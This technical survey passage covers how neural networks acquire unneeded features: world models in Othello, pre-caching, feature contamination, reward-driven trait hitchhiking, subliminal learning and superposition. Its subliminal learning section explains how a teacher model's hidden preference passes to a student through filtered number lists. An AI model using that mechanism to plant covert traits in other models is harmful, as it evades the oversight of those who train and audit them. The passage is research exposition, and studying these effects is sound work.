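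It also fits evidence that these world models are brittle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks briefly on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how the networks labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the full board should treat any two different boards as distinct. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The four other network designs showed the same pattern.

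The missing distinctions are the ones for which Rofin and colleagues found no direct signal. But the transformer still represents much of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which colour had more discs, a task that depends on every disc, including the useless ones. It reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the same design without earlier training on Othello.

Testing whether a network's moves are legal can't show how much of the board it represents. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two boards can allow the same next moves and differ only in what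 they allow many moves later, so a feature that distinguishes them doesn't help predict the next move but does help predict later ones.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that even successful probes might wrongly indicate a sound world model. It cites evidence that board probes are causally connected to an Othello network's moves, and also evidence that the network's world model is fragmented.

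### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often use a language model's current activations to predict words several tokens ahead. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes features for later use even though they don't help with the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to be the ones needed at later positions.

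They first built a task that strongly favours pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and usually has to output x, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps if each position computes its own sine in advance. Ordinary networks did this, and myopic ones failed. At p = 0.01, the normalised loss was 0.096 for the ordinary network, 1.10 for the myopic one and 1.26 for always answering zero. Training built the feature even though, at this p, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

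The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. The same design without access to earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context from activations that the network computed only for their own immediate predictions. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, although 0.12 nats is still a substantial gap.

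Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Averaged over ten runs, their myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and their ordinary models 2.53. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical links worked about equally well in both, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. The exception was a feature for how far into the original story a token came. Its pre-cached influence exceeded its direct influence in the two middle layers.

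Several differences could explain why the gap was 0.76 nats in one study and 0.12 in the other. The TinyStories models had only four layers and trained for 1,000 steps. The two versions of myopic training may also differ in severity. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that turn earlier activations into a form a head can read, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after that conversion, so later losses can't adjust those weights. A model trained under this stricter version would be trained less to use even the breadcrumbs.

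Wu and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion. They started from trained models rather than random weights, so some of the gap could come from disrupting features the models already had. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

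Pre-caching makes the current prediction worse, since the same activations have to serve both purposes. Wu and colleagues estimated how much worse by training a second GPT-2 that read earlier activations from a frozen ordinary model, so its own activations only had to serve the immediate prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's.

Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, separated the two jobs by adding an extra token after every input token. The extra token makes the prediction, while the input token's activations remain available to later positions. This lowered the loss by 0.042 nats in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 nats in one with 1.7 billion. Much of the gain came from the extra computation. At every size, the loss was about 0.02 nats lower than in a control that had the same extra tokens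 but didn't separate the jobs.

A feature for a future word can also help predict the immediate token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they analysed this way, with 14 billion weights, represents "accountant" at "is" and uses it to choose "an" over "a". Ablating such features made "an" less likely where it was correct but hardly affected sentences that needed "a". The "accountant" feature that a probe finds two tokens early is therefore useful, and not necessarily pre-cached.

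Rhyming couplets are closer to pre-caching. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features for a rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line, and attention heads retrieve them near the end of the second. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound at the end of the first line, the models completed the couplet with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did, so storing the sound seems to involve little planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes planning information that a probe can detect from places where changing that information alters the output, and finds that those places depend on a model's size and design.

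### What the finished weights of Gemma 2 reveal

Measuring influence over a full training run is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2, an open language model with 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues used ablations of the finished network instead. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature w, they found places where it was most active, set it to zero there, and compared the predictions with and without it. If D_0 is the change in the immediate prediction and D_1, D_2 and so on are the changes in later ones, then

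Q(w) = (D_1 + D_2 + …) / D_0.

Each D is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If removing a feature changes the immediate prediction by 0.02 nats and later predictions by 0.5 nats in total, Q is 25.

The values ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. One of the lowest belonged to a feature for the article "An", and the highest to a feature for programming terms connected with class and method definitions. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. This may be because a class definition matters long after it appears, while a closing bracket or fixed syntax matters only for the next token.

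Rofin and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on Gemma's activations to identify tokens up to five places further ahead. The features it relied on tended to have low Q, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation for this kind of look-ahead. This is consistent with the large gap on TinyStories, because a pre-cached feature can hold an intermediate result, such as whether the previous token was A, without indicating which word will come later.

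Q describes the network only near its final weights. Relating Q to the parts of the gradient requires a first-order approximation and the assumption that the model fits the data perfectly. A feature could have formed early in training because it helped the immediate prediction, and only afterwards become useful for predicting later tokens. Q would then be high even though pre-caching didn't create the feature.

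The measure is also poorly suited to finding features that exist only because of sharing. If a feature has no effect at some position, both halves of the ratio are zero there. The researchers excluded 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them changed the predictions too little. These features may have no use at the tested positions, but they might equally have uses more than ten tokens later, beyond the end of the test, or backups that hide their benefit from ablation. The researchers tested each feature where it was most active, so they may also have missed useless copies at other positions. Finding those would require ablating the same feature separately at many positions and following the effects through the rest of the text.

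## Features carried along by learning something else

A feature can also grow because weight changes that improve something else happen to strengthen it. Weight sharing between positions can cause this hitchhiking, but hitchhiking can also occur at the position where the network makes its prediction.

Hitchhiking differs from spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from horses, and most of its cow pictures contain grass while most of its horse pictures don't. Gradient descent learns to detect grass because using it to predict the label lowers the training loss, even though the network will do badly on a picture of a cow on a beach. Now suppose grass is equally common behind both animals, so detecting it doesn't help tell them apart. If the neurons that respond to cows come to respond to grass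 anyway, the grass feature has hitchhiked.

### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a simple network can pick up irrelevant features in this way. Their data have two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is

x = Σ_core y z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j.

Each m_j is the direction of one feature, at right angles to all the others, and z_j is that feature's strength, a random number between 0 and 1. Core features indicate the label because they point one way in positive examples and the opposite way in negative ones, while background features do not depend on the label. The strengths are independent of one another.

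The network has a single layer of n neurons and outputs

h(x) = Σ_k a_k ReLU(w_k · x).

ReLU(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron fires only if its weights w_k match the input well enough. Each a_k stays fixed at 1/n or −1/n. Training adjusts the weights w_k by gradient descent on batches of examples, with a little weight decay.

With high probability, a sizeable share of the neurons come to fire on almost all examples of one class and almost none of the other. These neurons' weights contain substantial amounts of both core and background features. The loss on new examples of the same kind falls close to zero, but it becomes large if the background features switch sign, because they then reduce the neurons' activations. If a linear function replaces the ReLU, the background weights stay about as small as they were at random initialization.

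The difference is easiest to see in one neuron with a positive a_k. Early in training, every example still contributes to the loss. Gradient descent then pushes the neuron's weight on feature j at a rate proportional to the average of

y × F × x_j,

where F is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, and x_j is the amount of feature j in the input. Suppose the neuron fires on 90% of positive examples and 30% of negative ones, and all the feature strengths average 0.5. Suppose also that, within each class, whether the neuron fires is independent of the strength of feature j. This isn't exactly true, because a strong feature can help the neuron fire, but each feature makes little difference if there are many of them.

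For a core feature, x_j = y z_j. The two factors of y cancel, so both classes push the weight in the same direction:

core push = ½(0.9 × 0.5) + ½(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30.

For a background feature, x_j = z_j, and the negative examples push the other way:

background push = ½(0.9 × 0.5) − ½(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.15.

A linear neuron responds to every example, so F is always 1 and the background push is ½(0.5) − ½(0.5) = 0. In the ReLU neuron the two terms don't cancel, because most negative examples don't make it fire and so contribute nothing to its gradient. If the neuron later fires on every positive example and no negative one, the core and background pushes both become 0.25 while the examples still contribute to the loss.

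The background feature carries no information about the label, yet its growth lowers the training loss. Because of the core features, the neuron fires on three times as many positive examples as negative ones, so a larger background weight raises its output mainly where the output should be higher. Deleting the background weights after training could therefore raise the loss. Feature contamination can explain why a network learns features it doesn't need, but it isn't enough to explain features whose removal has no effect.

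The theory covers a very small network. To look for the same effect in deep networks, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of pretrained image models such as CLIP, which handle unfamiliar kinds of picture unusually well. The copies did about as well as the originals on ordinary test images but much worse on unfamiliar ones. On datasets based on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals.

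Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because the originals' representations should contain the same correlations. That seems right, but it doesn't establish contamination, because a copy that matches the original on one set of images could differ from it on others for many reasons.

Contamination requires class-selective neurons, and the copies' neurons were much more class-selective than those of untrained networks. Leavitt and Morcos found that classifiers learn far more selectivity than they need, which suggests that this condition is common. Zhang and colleagues also added red pixels around the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with no relation between the red and the labels. Visualisations of the features in a network trained on these images had visibly different colours from those in a network trained on the originals, so the network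 seems to have learned the red even though it didn't predict the labels. This is the closest test of the theory in a deep network, but it relies on inspecting pictures and doesn't measure what the red contributed to the loss.

### Selection in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model answers each prompt several times, a reward function scores the answers, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Any other property that the higher-scoring answers share, such as a particular tone, becomes more likely too.

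Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to track how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let T be its average over all outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. If s also changes by Δs during the update, the new average is E[ω(s + Δs)], where E means the average over the outputs before the update. The change in the average is therefore

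ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs].

The probabilities must still sum to 1 after the update, so E[ω] = 1, and E[s] is the same as E[ω]E[s]. The first two terms are then the covariance of ω and s:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the trait within the same output.

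Suppose 40% of a model's outputs contain an apology, and an update multiplies the probability of each of these outputs by 1.2. The share with an apology rises to 48%. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the whole change. The transmission term is zero because a text that contains an apology still contains one after the update.

The Price equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues test whether a limited sample of outputs is enough to estimate its terms. The equation also can't predict the course of training, because ω depends on the updated model. A positive covariance doesn't show whether the trait led to the reward or only appeared in the same outputs as something that did.

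One experiment replaced the neural network with a table that had a separate adjustable number for each of 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no influence on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. We know this was hitchhiking because adding the trait to an answer without changing its quality wouldn't change the reward.

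### Does following a hint count as hitchhiking?

The same test gives a different result for Soubki and colleagues' main experiment with a language model. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint's accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% across runs.

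To measure how much the model relied on hints, the researchers showed it each of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer followed the hint. They ran each condition three times. With four options, guessing at random earns an average reward of 0.25, so the gain from copying the hint is easy to calculate.

| How often the hint was right in training | Gain from copying it, compared with guessing | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
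|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |

Estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured change in hint-following by less than 0.016 on average at the end of training, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

Soubki and colleagues count a trait as a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it. Following hints meets this definition, but so does careful arithmetic, because the reward function checks only the final answer. If a hint is right 75% of the time, copying it earns reward directly, so no other trait has to carry it along. This is a case of spurious correlation, because the hint predicts the right answer in training but misleads the model when the hints are wrong. The table supports this reading, since the habit appeared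 only where copying beats guessing.

Models trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so doing the sum is more accurate than copying even a hint that is right 90% of the time. The models probably learned to copy because copying helped before they had learned the arithmetic.

The paper's comparison with long-tailed widowbirds has the same problem. It presents the males' long tails as a sign of fitness that doesn't itself increase fitness, but the experiment it cites found that lengthening a male's tail increased its mating success. The paper's other example works better. Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

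### Reward and internal features

Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 features from a sparse autoencoder while a 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model learned to solve school maths problems. Before training, they chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only the layers after it, so a feature's activation on a given text couldn't change.

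Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from about 16% to 63% over the run. The estimated covariances predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98.

This kind of growth came from the model writing more text of the sort that activates the features. The weights that compute them stayed frozen, so nothing new was built. The researchers also didn't test whether the features helped to produce correct answers. Some could have been carried along without helping, while others could be part of the computation that earned the reward.

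When the researchers trained all 24 layers, the network could also change how strongly it represented a feature in the same text, so the transmission term was no longer zero. Transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change for the positively correlated features, but only 2% as large for the negatively correlated ones.

For one of the positively correlated features, the two terms had opposite signs. Over the first three updates, text that activates the feature became more common, raising its average activation by about 0.10. But the feature also activated more weakly on the same text, lowering the average by about 0.15. Its average activation therefore fell, despite its correlation with reward. The original estimates relied on few effective samples because the model's outputs had changed so much, but fresh samples gave the same signs in all three runs.

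A feature's correlation with reward is a poor guide to whether training will strengthen the structure that computes it. Selection for reward determines which texts the model writes, but the feature's activation on a fixed text can change only if the weights change. That change depends on how the feature's weights overlap with the weights that reward-driven updates move.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, and train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model,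 without the instruction. After training, the researchers ask it to name its favourite animal.

The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before this training and in 91.1% afterwards. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers chose cats in 2.9% of its answers.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows why it helps for the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Suppose a task depends only on u, and the network also has an unrelated output equal to u + v. Both weights start at 0. Training on the task raises the teacher's u to 0.1, which also raises its unrelated output to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the unrelated output. Both weights affect that output equally, so each rises to 0.05. The student gets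 half the teacher's change in u without training on the task.

If the student's weights instead start at 0.15 each, its unrelated output starts at 0.3 and has to fall by 0.2 to match the teacher's. Both weights fall by 0.1, and u moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's u. Most of this change corrects for the difference in starting weights, which hides what the teacher learned.

The general argument takes a few lines. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the shared starting weights. The teacher takes one small step, −ηg. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the unrelated outputs with respect to the weights, so the teacher's step changes those outputs by about −ηJg. If the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

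Δθ = −εη JᵀJg,

where ε is the size of the student's steps. The task loss then changes by about

g · Δθ = −εη |Jg|².

This can't be positive, so to a first approximation the student's step never makes the student worse at the task. The argument holds only if g and J are the same for both models, which is why the starting weights matter. It also covers only one step, and the slopes change during training.

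Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. Their networks had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, where chance is about 10%.

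At 78% of steps, the student's updates pointed slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the student's gradient and the gradient for digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. These small effects add up over thousands of weights and many steps.

Kitkana and Arora then removed, at each step, the part of the student's gradient that improved digit recognition. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before, so its training loss didn't depend on the ability to recognize digits. This is unusually clear evidence that the student had gained that ability as a side effect of learning the extra outputs, because the researchers cancelled only the overlap between the two gradients. A penalty on digit recognition could also have disturbed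 weights that the extra outputs need.

### How much shared starting weights matter

In a similar digit experiment by Li and colleagues, students reached 75% accuracy if they shared the teacher's starting weights and 10% if they didn't. But shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) got transfer with randomly restarted hidden layers, and even between different network designs, as long as the final layers that produce the outputs were compatible. This makes sense if those layers use the same activations, because matching the extra outputs then pushes the student's activations towards the teacher's, and the digit outputs can use them.

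Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied language models' starting weights separately from their training data. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The last column gives the typical increase in the animal's probability among those students.

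| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
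| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is well above chance in all eight results, but much weaker than transfer within one model. Sharing only the starting weights helps in Pythia but makes no clear difference in OLMo. Transfer seems to depend most on the two models still being similar when the student's training begins, which a shared start doesn't guarantee after long training on different text. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need so much training on numbers that it damaged the student's ability to model ordinary language.

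Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. But those include probabilities for animal names, even when the text mentions no animals. When the researchers excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply. Transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million almost disappeared, so that student had mostly been learning the preference directly from the animal-name probabilities.

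### What the numbers teach

The number lists also have some relation to the trait. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the effect to rare tokens at which teachers with different preferences would make different predictions. Hiding these tokens from the student mostly stopped the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, and in OLMo, 5 to 36%. Learning to produce certain numbers slightly more often can therefore be enough to give the student a preference for an animal.

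How strongly learning the numbers affects the student's preferences depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the student fits the numbers with a change that also affects its preferences. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, and Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) did too with a related method in *Subliminal Steering*, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

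The preference may also stay dormant. Nief and colleagues trained a student model, under Qwen's default instructions, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one version, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time under the same instructions but 13% with no instructions, close to the original model's 9%.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a direction in activation space. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in a similar one. Adding the student's direction to the original model made it favour the animal. Cancelling the shift along that direction in the student removed more than half of the effect. Students also learned random directions that the researchers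 added to a teacher's activations, although these didn't produce any recognisable trait.

Adding the teacher's direction to the original model also lowered its loss on the teacher's numbers. The direction therefore helps with the student's training task, and it affects answers to questions about animals only as a side effect. Ablating it from the student would probably raise the loss on the numbers, even though a researcher who found it there and labelled it a "cat" feature might conclude that it has no use in predicting them.

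## Superposition and neurons that share features by accident

Changing one feature's direction can also affect other features if their directions overlap. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. It can produce many responses that look pointless, even though the arrangement as a whole lowers the loss.

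### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h, and outputs

ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b contains an adjustable bias for each feature. Column i of W is the direction w_i that stores feature i, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back. The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

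With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were more often zero. When they were rarely zero, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A network can store two features in one dimension with few errors if both features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first is present, the second output receives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so both outputs are correct. If both are present, which happens with probability p², they cancel and both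 outputs are wrong.

The average squared error is therefore 2p². If the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the error is p. At p = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005 and dropping the second feature gives 0.05. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below ½.

A linear probe would be misleading for this network. The best linear probe on h explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, although the ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly.

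Superposition causes interference, meaning that one feature changes the reading of another. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one feature has the value 1, the readings of its two neighbours rise to cos 72° = 0.31, although neither is present. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers the correct one from 1 to 0.69.

### When a feature earns a share of the space

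Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 if w_i is at right angles to every other direction, ½ for each feature in an opposite pair, and ⅖ for each feature in the pentagon. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

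At the lowest possible loss, giving any of the features that share dimensions a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, shifting capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if, at C = 1, more capacity would still reduce the loss more for it than for the others, and it gets no capacity if, even at C = 0, more capacity would reduce the loss less.

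Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a network that has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

The first part is the error from giving features the wrong strength, and the second is interference. The average fourth power of a feature's value, k, is large for rare features. For example, if a feature is nonzero with probability p and, when nonzero, is equally likely to be 1/√p or −1/√p, then k is 1/p.

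Suppose such a network has two neurons and four features, and each feature is nonzero one time in eleven, so k = 11. The paper's formulas give the following allocation.

| Importance | Capacity | Fall in loss per unit of extra capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 450 |
| 6.4 | 0.55 | 200 |
| 5.6 | 0.45 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |

The two middle features share a dimension and together contribute 119 to the loss. If the network dropped the less important of the two, they would contribute 314. But if the features were nonzero a third of the time, so that k = 3, sharing would contribute 103 and dropping the feature only 63. In this model, sharing never gives a lower loss than dropping the less important feature when k is 3 or less.

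The threshold depends on the task and the loss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), whose networks had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 neurons. Networks trained on squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

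### What superposition explains

Superposition explains why a useful network can contain responses that serve no purpose. The false readings in the pentagon raise the loss, but training keeps them because the network can't remove them without storing some feature less well.

Superposition can also explain components that only correct errors caused by other components. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues describe how some features in this network excited unrelated outputs while other neurons inhibited those outputs. Someone who looked only at an inhibiting neuron would see it suppress an output unrelated to its input, but this suppression lowers the loss by limiting the errors that come from sharing neurons.

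Overlap also complicates ablation. In the one-dimensional example, ablating the first feature's direction erases the second feature too, so the rise in loss measures the benefit of both. A feature that does not lower the loss could therefore look useful if its direction overlapped with that of a useful feature.

Superposition can't explain why training would build a feature that has no value for any prediction, immediate or later. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature with zero importance gets zero capacity, because storing it would only add errors to the output. A feature like that needs another explanation, such as hitchhiking.

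### Two features on one neuron by chance

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, though they are often taken as a sign of it. If two features each lie along a different neuron and we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another way neurons can come to share features, called incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights can favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both connections even though other neurons are free.

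An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the dynamics in a network with n features and at least as many neurons. The network outputs ReLU(WWᵀx), where row W_i of W now lists the weights that connect feature i to each neuron. Every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The output matches the input exactly if every W_i has length 1 and no two rows have a positive dot product. The error can therefore be zero whether each feature has its own neuron or two features share one with weights 1 and −1.

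Training also includes an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. Apart from a constant factor, gradient flow then gives

dW_i/dt = (1 − |W_i|²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i).

The first term lengthens W_i until it reaches length 1. The sum pushes W_i away from rows that point in a similar direction. The penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, whatever its size.

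This combination leaves each feature on a single neuron. Ignoring the sum, suppose |W_i|² = 0.9 and λ = 0.025. A weight of 0.30 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.005, while a weight of 0.20 shrinks at the same rate. Weights shrink when they are below λ/(1 − |W_i|²), which is 0.25 here and rises as the length of W_i approaches 1. More and more weights fall below this threshold until, after a time of roughly 1/λ, only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

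When two features have their largest weights on the same neuron, the outcome depends on the signs of those weights. If the signs match, the features' rows have a positive dot product, and the sum shrinks both weights until the neuron stops representing one or both features. If the signs differ, the dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Nothing then pushes the features apart, so both stay on the neuron and their weights grow to 1 and −1.

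The resulting neuron is useful, because ablating it would delete both features. But pairing the features has no benefit, since the network would do just as well with them on separate neurons.

Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Noise could favour storing a feature on one neuron. For example, suppose it randomly adds 0.1 or −0.1 to each neuron's activation. If the network reads a feature from one neuron with weight 1, the noise in the reading is always 0.1 in size. If it reads the feature from 100 neurons with weights of 0.1, the noise has the same typical size but rises above 0.1 about 14% of the time. When another feature pushes the reading down to −0.1, the ReLU removes all the noise in the one-neuron version but lets some through in the 100-neuron version.

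With this kind of noise, accidental sharing can even lower the loss slightly in a network without biases. If two features have weights 1 and −1 on the same neuron and only one is present, the other's reading is about −1, too far below zero for the noise to make it positive. If they are on separate neurons, the absent feature's reading is 0 plus noise, and the ReLU passes the noise half of the time.

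### How many accidents to expect

With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each feature settles at random on one of m neurons, any given pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/2m,

which is 4.95 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons. These pairs occupy slightly fewer neurons, 4.64 on average, because three features on one neuron count as three pairs.

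*Incidental polysemanticity* uses the same formula for collisions but predicts only about n²/4m polysemantic neurons at the end of training, or 2.5 in this example. That is about half the number of collisions, because only collisions with opposite signs survive. Replacing n(n − 1) with n² makes almost no difference for large n.

The researchers tested the prediction with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the measured numbers followed it fairly closely. The researchers don't have a full theory of how the three terms in the equation interact. The simple count also leaves out new collisions that could occur when a feature loses one neuron and settles on another.

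Adding spare neurons is therefore a poor way to prevent accidental sharing. With 100 features, 100 neurons are enough for each feature to have its own, but the expected number of cases of accidental sharing stays above one until there are about 2,500 neurons.

### The objection about features that occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* suspected that the result depends on training inputs that never contain two features at once. If features appeared independently and often enough, the commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, probably to zero with enough training. Two features with weights 1 and −1 cancel when both appear, as in the one-dimensional example. If each appears 1% of the time, the cancellation adds 0.0002 to the average error, but at 30% it adds 0.18.

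Lecomte agreed that the assumption matters and is worth testing, but argued that it is fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. That seems plausible for topics such as airplanes and dogs, but less so for broad features such as a text's language and tone.

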